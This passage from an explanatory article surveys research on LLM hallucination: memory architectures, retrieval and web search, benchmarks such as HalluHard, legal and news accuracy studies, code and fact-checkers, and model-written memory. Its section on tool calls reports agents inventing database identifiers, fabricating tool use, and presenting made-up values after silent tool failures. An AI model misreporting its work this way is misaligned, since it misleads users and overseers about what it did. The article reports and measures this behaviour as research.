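Wei and colleagues replaced the store with a second neural network. They trained this network, which has 1 billion parameters, to imitate the predictions that kNN-LM would make from 5 billion tokens of text. This shrinks the memory from 40 terabytes to 4 gigabytes and makes it much faster, but the facts are again stored in weights. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, the network could hold less than half a bit for each token it trained on.

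On five question-answering tests, the extra network raised Mistral 7B's average accuracy from 32.1 to 36.1, while ordinary retrieval raised it to 33.4. Wei and colleagues also report fewer hallucinations, based on a rise from 54.0% to 64.1% on the question-answering part of HaluEval. This test measures how well a model spots false content in text it is given, not how often it writes false content. Ordinary retrieval scored slightly higher on this test, at 65.1%.

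The Chinese developer DeepSeek has tried a built-in memory at a larger scale. Its design, Engram, stores learned numbers in a large table. According to *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026), software uses each run of two or three tokens to calculate an address in the table, then adds the numbers at that address to the network's calculation. This spares the network from using computation on fixed phrases. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) covers versions with 26.7 billion and 39.5 billion parameters, of which 5.7 billion and 18.5 billion are in the table. The evaluation covers language modelling, knowledge, reasoning, reading comprehension, and code and mathematics. The knowledge tests show whether a model gets more facts right, but no category covers hallucination or abstention.

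| Design | What the memory contains | Can people read it? | Does deleting an entry remove the fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMLM | Three-part records | Yes | Largely, if the annotator caught every mention |
| Co-LMLM | Short stretches of source text | Yes, but not the queries | Largely, under the same condition |
| kNN-LM | One next token per position | Only token by token | No, the weights may also hold it |
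| RETRO | Passages | Yes | No, the weights may also hold it |
| Memory³ | Numbers computed from passages | Through the original passages | No, the weights may also hold it |
| MLP Memory | The weights of a second network | No | It has no separate entries |
| Engram | Learned numbers for short token sequences | No | It has no entries for single facts |

Only the first two designs come close to the persistent, checkable store required by the argument for a separate memory. Researchers have tested them only in small models. The models pretrained from scratch had fewer than 400 million parameters, and the Llama model that Zhao and colleagues adapted for the deletion test had 1 billion.

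### Teaching a planner to ask for facts

Another approach is to keep pretraining unchanged and train an existing model to request facts. In *Distilling Reasoning Without Knowledge*, Kietkajornrit, Tarifi and Asgharbeygi (2026) had GPT-5.2 write plans for answering 1,596 questions, without answering them. One question is how long Elon Musk has been chief executive of X Corp. The plan is to find out who holds the post, check whether it is Musk, find the date he started and today's date, and calculate the difference. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on these plans, which contained no answers or search results.

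When a user asks a question, this planner writes the list of requests. Software sends them to Google, and ordinary copies of Qwen3-8B extract the facts, do the calculations and write the answer. Their instructions are to use only the retrieved facts and to say when these are insufficient.

Kietkajornrit and colleagues tested the system on SEAL-0, a set of 111 questions that its creators selected because strong models repeatedly failed them.

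| Set-up | Correct answers | Accuracy | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone, with reasoning | 2 | 1.8% | 159.9 seconds |
| Search, with an untrained planner that reasons first | 4 | 3.6% | 107.9 seconds |
| Search, with an untrained planner that does not | 7 | 6.3% | 41.1 seconds |
| Search, with the trained planner | 12 | 10.8% | 27.8 seconds |

The trained planner was clearly faster, but it beat the best untrained planner's accuracy by only five questions, which could easily be due to chance. OpenAI's o3 had earlier scored 17.1% on these questions using ChatGPT's own search.

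Despite the title, the planner had knowledge of its own. Its plans contained no answers, but it began as Qwen3-8B, which had already learned many facts in pretraining. The model that wrote the final answers had also learned many facts this way. The experiment therefore can't show whether a network could plan well without those facts. Kietkajornrit and colleagues describe the system as resistant to hallucination, but they report only accuracy and speed. The best version failed 99 questions, and their results don't show how many of these it answered falsely and how many it declined to answer.

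## Retrieval and web search in practice

The LMLM looks facts up in a database that its developers built from its own training text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude more often search the open web or a collection of documents, where sources contradict each other and some are wrong. Their networks also learned many facts in pretraining, so an answer can mix information from a retrieved page with information stored in the weights.

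### Early evidence

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) gave retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) its name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about 100 words and converted each into a list of numbers. To answer a question x, their software converts the question too, picks the passages with the most similar lists, and combines the answers that the network would give after reading each one:

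p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z), summing over the chosen passages z

The weight p(z | x) rises with the similarity between passage z and question x, and p(y | x, z) is the probability of answer y given both. Suppose one passage has a weight of 0.7 and gives the right answer a probability of 90%, while another has a weight of 0.3 and gives it 20%. The right answer then has a probability of 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 20% = 69%.

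Human judges compared quiz clues written by the RAG model with clues from a similar model without retrieval. They found the RAG model's clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs and less factual in 7.1%. Lewis and colleagues also replaced the whole index without retraining the network. With a 2016 copy of Wikipedia, the model correctly named 70% of a set of world leaders from that year, but only 4% of those who held the same posts in 2018. With a 2018 copy, it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to dialogue, and human evaluators again found substantially fewer invented facts.

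In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a model alternate between written reasoning and Wikipedia searches, a pattern many search agents use today. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several pages, it got 27.4% right, slightly less than the 29.4% it got by reasoning without search. But in a sample of failures, the researchers attributed 56% of those without search to invented facts, and none of those with it. Search reduced invented facts without increasing correct answers, so the two are separate outcomes. A third is whether the sources a model cites support its claims.

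### Where a false statement can get through

Either the model or the software around it has to decide whether to search. A model that searches only when it is unsure would probably skip some of the searches it needs most, because the subject seems familiar. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asked models 350 short questions about obscure or invented things, without letting them search. The models tended to abstain on invented artworks and research papers, but more often gave false answers about real ones that were little known, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations. The paper suggests that a real but obscure item appears in the training text just enough to prompt a guess. Co-LMLM did better when its developers forced it to look something up before each answer.

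When a model writes a search query, any mistake in the user's question can carry over into it. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a test of six models with web search. Each day from 9 to 22 February 2026, researchers asked them questions in six languages based on BBC News reports. A wrong name in the question, for instance, makes a correct answer harder to reach. The user's attitude may matter too. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) compares how assistants handle a claim from a fact-checker and from a user who already believes it. It also cites earlier evidence that questions with false premises make AI systems more likely to accept misinformation.

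A search engine ranks pages partly by how well they match the query. A page can match well and still be outdated or lack the fact the user needs. Yao and colleagues blamed unhelpful search results for 23% of their search model's failures.

Even when the right document is the first search result, the model may not read the part that matters. Search engines return short extracts, and the full text may be in a format the model cannot open. Fan and colleagues found this problem with research papers, many of which are available mainly as PDFs. The tested models could find links to these files but not open them, so they had to describe a paper's details without having read it.

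The model also has to reconcile retrieved text with what it learned in training. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested this by altering the answers in documents on subjects such as drug dosages and Olympic records. Models whose original answer was correct switched to the false one more than 60% of the time. They were less likely to switch if the false value was wildly implausible, and more likely if they had been unsure of their original answer.

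Simply trusting documents less would not fix this, because it would also stop models from correcting their own mistakes. Suppose a page is right with probability r, the weights are right with probability m, and errors in one are independent of errors in the other. If the two disagree and one of them is right, the odds that it is the page are

r(1 − m) / m(1 − r)

Suppose a page with a 90% chance of being right disagrees with the model's weights. If the question is obscure and the weights have only a 30% chance of being right, the odds favour the page by 21 to 1. If the fact is well known and the weights have a 99% chance, the odds favour the weights by 11 to 1. A model would need good estimates of both probabilities to choose well, and familiarity with a topic is a poor guide to whether the weights are right. It is especially misleading for facts that have changed since training, such as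 who holds a political office, because years of older text may have made the model very confident in the previous answer.

Finally, the model writes its answer and attaches citations. It can add details that none of its sources contain, and a citation beside such a detail makes it look checked. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" cites the paper that introduced the test. The citation accurately identifies a real paper, but SimpleQA was designed to use only questions whose answers do not change over time.

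### HalluHard

HalluHard mainly measures this kind of error. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. One legal question concerns a mechanic on trial for assaulting a nurse. The night before the assault, the mechanic told a witness about plans to visit a city 1,000 miles away. The model has to explain whether the witness may testify about that conversation. The research questions come from the abstracts of papers published by 2023, half with 5 to 30 citations and half with more than 1,000.

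A second language model plays the user. It reads the conversation so far and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. Every question also tells the model under test to cite sources for its factual claims. Software then checks the answers in these steps:

1. A language model extracts individual claims and the source cited for each.
2. It searches the web for evidence, up to five times per claim, until it has enough to judge.
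3. The software fetches full pages and PDFs and selects the most relevant passages.
4. A judge decides whether the cited source exists with the details given, and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 questions from each of the first three subjects and checked up to five claims per answer, for a maximum of 1,500 claims per model and subject. For coding, the judge counts a whole response as a hallucination if it includes even one package, import or function that doesn't exist, so the coding figures are not comparable with the others.

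Fan and colleagues tested two models both with and without web search. The table shows the percentage of claims, or of responses for coding, that counted as hallucinations:

| Model | Search | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | Off | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | On | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
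| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by a little over a quarter for GPT-5.2. The rate fell most on research and medicine, where both models did worst without search. It was higher with search for GPT-5.2 on legal questions (by 2.1 percentage points) and for Opus 4.5 on coding (by 3.3 points), but these differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. GPT-5.2's legal rate varied by more than that without search, from 25.7% to 33.5%, when Fan and colleagues changed only how much the model reasoned.

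The judge makes mistakes too. Two postgraduate students labelled more than 120 claims by hand, and the judge agreed with their consensus on 97.0% of the references but only 87.9% of the decisions about content. The models tested are also about a year old. Newer models make far fewer errors on AA-Omniscience when they answer from their weights, so their hallucination rates on HalluHard are probably lower as well.

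For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report separately how often the reference failed and how often the content did. Subtracting the reference failures from all hallucinations leaves the claims that cite a real source which doesn't support them:

| Out of every 100 research claims | Reference missing or wrong | Real source, but it does not support the claim | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
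| GPT-5.2, search off | 28 | 47 | 25 |
| GPT-5.2, search on | 6 | 46 | 47 |
| Opus 4.5, search off | 39 | 45 | 16 |
| Opus 4.5, search on | 7 | 23 | 70 |

With search, both models nearly stopped citing papers that don't exist, but the share of GPT-5.2's claims that misdescribed a real source barely changed. These errors are harder for a reader to catch because the link works and the title looks right. Checking whether the cited decisions existed would have exposed the invented ones in *Mata v. Avianca*, but the same check would miss most of GPT-5.2's errors here.

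Fan and colleagues think the two models differ partly because of what they cite. Opus 4.5 cited encyclopaedic sources much more often, while GPT-5.2 retrieved more research papers, which it often could not open. If they are right, Opus 4.5's advantage comes partly from choosing pages it could read. However, an encyclopaedia entry is not always the best authority for a claim about research.

HalluHard counts a claim as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't support it, even if the claim is true. Without search, the model also has to recall its references from its weights, and references are arbitrary facts. Some of the improvement in the table therefore comes from better citations, and the figures don't show how much comes from more accurate claims. Coding is the clearest exception, because a call to a function that doesn't exist is wrong regardless of any citation. In coding, search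 halved GPT-5.2's rate but didn't lower Opus 4.5's.

The benchmark doesn't measure whether a model answers the question correctly either. Fan and colleagues check a fixed number of claims per answer so that a model can't gain much by writing less, but it could still score well by making safe, obvious claims that barely address the question.

On subjects that require citations, hallucination rates rose as the models answered follow-up questions. A model's input includes its earlier answers along with the new question, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first answer reappeared later. A false statement that comes from the weights can therefore become part of the text on which later answers are based. In coding, hallucination rates fell over the conversation, apparently because the questions became narrower.

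### Legal research tools

A specialised database excludes many of the open web's bad sources. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led study, tested whether that is enough to prevent hallucination in commercial tools that retrieve legal documents before answering. LexisNexis, one of the companies behind these tools, had advertised hallucination-free legal citations. In 2024, the researchers put about 200 legal questions to each tool. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or wrongly claimed that a source supported it.

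Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers accurate and 17% hallucinated. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% of questions and hallucinated on 33%. A third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, had the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI, but gave incomplete answers or none on more than 60% of questions. GPT-4, a general chatbot of the time, hallucinated on 43% of questions without retrieval, more than any of the three tools. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, though, because the tools may also have used different models and instructions.

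Some of the errors began with genuine sources. Asked about the constitutional standard for abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. A search for relevant cases will find *Casey*, but the text of the decision contains no warning that it no longer applies. The tool needed a record of the conditions under which the case holds, and Gao and colleagues want every entry in a store to include such a record. Ask Practical Law AI made a different kind of error. The researchers asked it why Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the decision legalising same-sex marriage. She had joined the majority, but the tool accepted the premise and added further errors.

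HalluHard reuses many of Magesh and colleagues' questions, and Opus 4.5 with web search had a hallucination rate of 33.0% on its legal section. Magesh and colleagues scored whole answers, while HalluHard scored individual claims and rejected any with a faulty citation, so comparing the two studies' rates doesn't show whether systems have improved since 2024.

### News and disputed claims

Questions about recent news require search, which also exposes a model to misinformation that was not in its training text. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly asks chatbots about false claims in the news. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), the rate at which chatbots repeated these claims doubled in the year to August 2025. During that year, developers gave chatbots access to the web and also made them decline fewer questions. Because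 both changes happened in the same period, NewsGuard's figures can't show how much of the increase came from search.

The Decoder reported that the AI search service Perplexity debunked every false claim in August 2024 but repeated 46.67% of them a year later. ChatGPT repeated 40%, Gemini 16.67% and Claude 10%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 30 prompts per chatbot, which would mean 14 failures for Perplexity and three for Claude. In a test of that size, small differences between chatbots could easily be due to chance, but the gap between Perplexity and Claude is less likely to be.

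NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. In a later test, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR concluded that the chatbots did surprisingly well. NewsGuard researchers helped write the test's 30 questions, which were based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. The two tests used different claims, so they don't establish that chatbots improved between January and August.

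For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested leading chatbots on more ordinary questions. They asked the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main falsehoods associated with the more sensitive topics. However, some answers gave outdated information as if it were current, or applied the rules of one part of the UK to all of it. An outdated answer could come from the weights, an old web page, or a failure to search. The findings don't distinguish between these causes, so they are evidence about how reliable chatbots are, but not about how much search helps.

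In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) also asked chatbots about fake images and false claims that were circulating online. Several models gave misinformation both before and after the charity published articles about them. Before publication, there may have been no good correction for a search to find. Afterwards there was at least one, so the models that still got it wrong had not searched, had not found the article, or had not used it.

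Better sources seem to help more than search alone. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, describes research led by Matthew DeVerna in which leading models fact-checked claims poorly even when they could reason at length and search the web. Using only their weights, the models had macro F1 scores of about 0.1 to 0.3. This score averages a model's performance over every possible verdict, such as true or false, and a perfect score is 1. Giving models high-quality evidence selected by people improved performance more than using a smarter model did. If a model can judge a claim correctly once it has good evidence, its main weakness is finding and choosing that evidence. But curated evidence makes the task easier, because someone has already decided which sources to trust.

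### Do tests without search still matter?

Tests such as AA-Omniscience are run without search, although most people now use chatbots that can search. Some developers argue that such tests therefore exaggerate how often users will see false statements.

The case for search is strong on short questions, where it can produce more correct answers and fewer false ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that gpt-5-thinking, without search, answered 55% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 40% incorrectly. Fan and colleagues note that the model can reach 95.1% accuracy with search, which means that at most 4.9% of its answers can be wrong. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers may be wrong, so there is little room left for improvement.

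Google's FACTS benchmark has one set of questions for models with search and another for models without it. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* presents the results as evidence that search tools help, but notes that Google's model leads a ranking Google designed. But the two sets contain different questions, so comparing their scores doesn't show how much search adds to any one answer.

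If a model searched for every statement it makes, the delay would be a bigger obstacle for someone waiting for an answer than the price of the searches. Searches by Fan and colleagues' judge cost about $0.11 for roughly 120 claims, or a tenth of a cent per claim, though the language model that read the results cost more. Kietkajornrit and colleagues' planner took 27.8 seconds per question. At that speed, looking up 20 claims in a biography one after another would take over nine minutes. Running the searches at the same time would shorten the wait, but the system would first have to identify the claims it was going to make. Any it missed would go unchecked, as some did in the LMLM's biographies.

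How much the weights matter depends on how many statements a search covers. If a share s of an answer's statements rests on a search, the overall error rate is

s × (error rate with search) + (1 − s) × (error rate from the weights)

Suppose a model searches for 80% of its statements and gets 2% of those wrong, then answers the rest from its weights and gets 20% of those wrong. Its overall error rate is 5.6%, and more than two thirds of the errors come from the statements it never looked up. A well-designed system would search for the claims it was most likely to get wrong, which would lower the 20% error rate, but this again depends on the model recognising those claims.

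Someone choosing a chatbot for everyday questions should therefore give most weight to tests with search on. Those tests should include more than short questions, because a model that is nearly perfect on SimpleQA with search can still cite real sources for claims those sources don't support. Results without search still help predict how a model will behave in long answers, when a search finds nothing, and when it has no web access. Developers can also reduce reliance on the model's weights by having software check each claim in a drafted answer, including claims the model did not look up.

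## Calculators, code and fact checkers

A search engine fetches existing text. A calculator or short program computes an answer, and a fact checker compares a finished statement with evidence. Developers use these other tools for errors that fetching more text would not fix, and for claims that a model never looked up.

### Answers that a program can work out

Code can settle questions such as how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, which DeepSeek-V3 got wrong. A model that can run code needs only one line of Python, "DEEPSEEK".count("D"), which returns 1. But the model can still set up the wrong calculation. If it divides 1,400 by 400 when the question calls for 400 divided by 1,400, the calculator will correctly return 3.5, but the answer should be about 0.29.

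Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, taught GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, when to call a calculator and other tools. They did not need people to label the training text:

1. Working from a few handwritten examples, GPT-J inserted possible calls into ordinary web text. One sentence said that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, had passed a test, and GPT-J put "Calculator(400 / 1400)" before the percentage.
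2. Software ran each call. Here the calculator returned 0.29.
3. The software kept a call only if its result made the next few tokens easier to predict.
4. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J on the text with the remaining calls.

The test in the third step was

L(without the result) − L(with the result) ≥ τ

where L is the training penalty on the next five tokens, with the nearest counting most, and τ is a threshold. The trained model calls its tools in much the same way as the LMLM queries its database.

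The filter compares a result only with the web text, so if the writer of a page had got the percentage wrong, it would probably have thrown out the correct calculation. At a threshold of 1, it kept just 994 calculator examples, compared with 20,587 for a tool that gives the date.

### Checking solutions with code

Code can also check an answer a model has already written. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) studied this in very small models, starting with the task of judging whether a + b = c. If a and b are whole numbers below M, there are about 2M³ such equations, or 2 billion for numbers below 1,000. Kang and colleagues argue that without a tool, a nearly error-free model must store an amount of information about its training examples that grows with M³. With a tool that checks the sum, the model doesn't need to store any.

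This resembles Houliston and colleagues' theorem about look-ups, but the claim about models without a tool is too strong. Column addition is a short procedure that works for numbers of any size, so a network that had learned it would not need a table of sums. However, Kang and colleagues call their setting idealised, and small models have trouble with sums in practice. Llama 3.2 1B became much worse at checking calculations as they grew from three to ten three-digit numbers, while a model with 3 billion parameters held steady. Letting the smaller model write code removed most of the drop.

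In the main experiment, the 1-billion-parameter model wrote 64 solutions to each mathematics problem. It then wrote four short programs to check each solution, and the software kept only the solutions that at least one program confirmed. A separately trained verifier scored these, either by writing a critique or by rating each step, and the software chose the final answer with the highest total score.

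| How the software chose among 64 solutions | MATH500 (harder problems) | GSM8K (school problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 45.8% | 69.5% |
| Written critique | 45.4% | 71.9% |
| Written critique and code | 50.6% | 74.6% |
| Step scores | 47.4% | – |
| Step scores and code | 53.2% | – |
| Code alone | 52.4% | 73.6% |

A single solution was right 27.0% of the time on MATH500 and 50.0% on GSM8K. Adding a second round of critique without code reached only 46.0% on MATH500, so the gain came from running code rather than from checking twice. Code alone also beat code with a written critique on MATH500. A program took about 611 tokens, compared with about 4,431 for a critique, but writing 64 solutions and checking them with both still took around 360,000 tokens per problem.

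In one problem, the model had to find x when half of 3x − 9 equals x + 37. Its solution multiplied 37 by 2, got 374, and ended with x = 383. The written critique marked every step as correct, but a program that solved the equation rejected the answer. The correct answer was 83. In another case, the model correctly answered 3√3/4, but its program compared two equivalent expressions written in different forms and reported a mismatch. With code added to the critique, the share of accepted solutions that were correct rose from 62% to 77%, while the share of correct solutions that were accepted fell from 78% to 74%.

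Kang and colleagues also tried the method on questions about health, economics and history, with Wikipedia abstracts in place of code. The results were less stable because the retrieved text varied in quality, and they improved when GPT-4o wrote the reference documents. The checker also passed any statement that the documents neither supported nor contradicted, whereas all the information needed to check a sum is always available to the program.

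### Proofs and records

In mathematics, reasoning can be fully verified. A proof checker such as Coq or Isabelle accepts a step only if it follows from axioms or earlier steps by a fixed rule. Readers don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, but they do have to confirm that the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, that the guarantee covers the formula and not the sentence translated into it.

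A program cannot deduce from axioms that Adam Kalai's birthday is in autumn. It can only compare a date with a record, so the check is only as reliable as the record. VeriFin, one of the systems in the survey, compares financial claims with filed data and uses a solver for the arithmetic. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the methods it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92. But if a company had filed false figures, VeriFin would confirm any claim that matched them.

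### Checking a draft claim by claim

Most claims can't be checked against an official filing, so an automatic fact checker has to find its own evidence. Like the software behind HalluHard, it usually splits the text into single claims, searches for evidence on each one and judges whether that evidence supports the claim. Some systems also have a model rewrite the claims that failed, and then check the new draft.

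SAFE, one of several checkers described in *ElementCheck* (2026), scores long answers in this way without rewriting them. In *DeepFact* (2026), Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues tested SAFE and other checkers on 621 claims from research reports written by AI agents. Their own checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, then retrieves documents and generates follow-up questions about each one.

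| Checker | Accuracy | Share of supported claims it accepted | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval using GPT-5 | 87.2% | 91.9% | – |

All but the last used GPT-4.1. Going by the published figures, about 60% of the claims were supported, so a program that accepted every claim would have beaten SAFE. SAFE reads short search extracts, and checkers of this kind often reject a claim when the extracts don't contain the evidence. Reading whole documents works better but costs more, at $1.16 per claim.

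Specialists with PhD-level training also struggled with the task. Working alone in their own fields, they judged only 60.8% of a hidden set of claims correctly. After three rounds of reviewing the checkers' arguments, they reached 90.9%. Those rounds also revised the benchmark's labels, and in two of them the specialists reviewed versions of DeepFact-Eval, so the labels may favour it somewhat.

### What correction does to the answer

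A checker can be fairly accurate and still make a draft worse. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, tracked how corrections affected the final answers. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about European heart guidelines from its weights. GPT-4.1-mini checked each claim against five passages from the guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote any claims that failed, up to three times. The researchers tested four ways of searching the guidelines, three times each, which gave 1,920 final answers.

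They then audited all 606 claims that the checker had rejected on its first pass. Only 284 (47%) were real errors. Another 235 were correct claims that the checker had misjudged, and the remaining 87 agreed with a different source or guideline version. A single run of the checker caught 36–41% of the errors that the audit confirmed, and three runs together caught 71–80%.

Masimov and colleagues report that 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, but that figure covers only errors the checker was still rejecting at the end. A doctor who reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts found five wrong. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 450 of 14,274, which is roughly one error for every four answers. The estimate has a wide range, from 95 to 963 errors, but the true share of answers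 with an error is probably well above 1.7%.

Counting each distinct claim once, rewriting cleanly fixed 38 of the 59 real errors but also turned 15 of the 75 misjudged claims into errors. The whole process cost under two cents per answer, far less than DeepFact-Eval, partly because the evidence came from four guidelines rather than the whole scientific literature.

Correction did better in another test. *FactCorrector* (2026) reports that its method raised the share of accurate claims by 21 percentage points on average across four models, although a rival method, CRITIC, lowered it for one of them. These scores don't measure whether the corrected text still answers the user's question. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives an example in which the software replaced an unsupported claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence from the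 source about its menu, which no longer answered the same question.

### Shared errors and weak sources

The survey *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the value of a second pass depends on what information it adds to the first. A different model may not add much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, which would explain part of the overlap, but more accurate models overlapped more. A model used as a judge therefore gave credit for errors it would have made itself.

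Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and models built for judging. In the heart study, GPT-5.4 reviewed the smaller checker's verdicts and agreed with 113 of its 235 mistaken rejections. The doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims, and 3 of the 11 that GPT-5.4 disputed were wrong, compared with 2 of the other 89. Disagreement was therefore more informative than agreement, and a developer could send disputed claims to a person for review.

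Searching gives the checker evidence that the writer lacked, but several pages may all copy one source. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that 18.9% of 200,000 news articles had a near-copy from another outlet. They also showed models false claims about invented people. The model phi4 accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% after a single report. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% after three copies, but none when told in a note that all three were reprints of one story.

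In a test on real articles with inserted claims, keeping only one report from each group of copies cut the share of false claims that phi4 accepted from 57–67% to 9%. The share was still 34% if someone had reworded the copies and added invented details. The method also can't detect outlets that agree to publish the same falsehood without copying each other.

### Claims out of context

Splitting a draft can change its meaning. If a draft states that a drug is safe for adults without kidney disease and the splitter drops the condition, the checker will test a different claim and may reject a true sentence. *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that the fragments may also be true when the original was not, which hides the error and raises the score.

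Splitting has no natural stopping point. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) shows that a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York could eventually yield the claim "California exists". Trivial claims like this would raise a draft's score without making it more accurate. Kekatos and colleagues describe the evidence on splitting as mixed and found no formal test of whether it preserves truth. Huang and colleagues avoid some of the problem by judging whole sentences, counting a sentence as unsupported if any part of it is.

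### Invented calls and results

A tool helps only if the model calls it correctly and accurately reports the result. In one case from *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026), a user asked a factory's AI agent about faults at the bonding station. The agent queried the database for "BOND-1", a name it had made up. The database returned no rows, and the agent reported that the station had no faults. In a later test of 72 calls, the model invented 43% of the identifiers.

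Such errors are also common in programming. *StateMirror* (2026) found at least one hallucinated tool call in 43.9% of 4,398 runs by coding agents. The share was 46.6% among failed runs and 32.3% among successful ones, so the agents evidently recovered in many cases.

Sometimes a model reports a result before the tool has run. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined the wrong runs of 13 models and found that between 0% and 42.5% involved fabricated tool use, depending on the model. In most of the cases examined in detail, the model wrote its request and its final answer together, and the surrounding software accepted the answer without running the tool. Stopping the model after each request would prevent this.

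Models also make up answers when a tool fails without reporting an error. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash tools that never returned a usable value. In 14.1% of its responses, the model presented a false or unusable value as the answer, or invented a reason for not giving one. This never happened when the tool reported an error, but it happened in 45.3% of responses when the tool reported success but the value was blanked out.

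Adding one sentence to the instructions, requiring the model to state whether retrieval had worked before it answered, cut the overall rate to 0.87%. That might not have helped with the bonding station, which didn't exist, so the database was correct to return nothing. Software could have caught the error by checking the station's name against the factory's list before running the query.

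## Memory that a system writes for itself

People maintain the factory's list of stations. ChatGPT, Claude and many AI agents also use records that a language model has written, usually notes about a user or project that carry over from one conversation to the next. These notes spare users from repeating themselves. But if a model misreads a conversation, it can record the mistake and repeat it months later.

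### How notes reach a later prompt

Most of these systems work in four steps:

1. A model reads the conversation and writes short statements worth keeping, such as "The project deadline is in September".
2. The software compares each statement with existing entries, then adds it, revises an old entry or discards it.
3. When the user asks something new, the software searches for relevant entries, often by similarity of meaning.
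4. It puts those entries into the prompt, where the model can use them like any other text.

The network's weights don't change when Claude saves notes. During a chat, it saves them as short files that users can open, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Developers can also give Claude a directory of notes for their own agents. In Anthropic's example, the model requests the directory's contents before it starts a task, and the developer's software returns them.

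ChatGPT's first memory feature, from 2024, took notes only during a conversation. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process, added in 2025 and rebuilt in 2026, that combines information from many past chats. It can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own test results, in which factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026 and accuracy over time rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. The scores don't distinguish false answers from missing ones.

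Someone other than the chatbot is responsible for each record in a curated database. A model also annotated the LMLM's database, but it worked from Wikipedia, which anyone can consult. A personal memory comes from private conversations full of jokes, hypothetical questions and changes of mind, and the user is often the only person who could spot an error.

### Guesses that become facts

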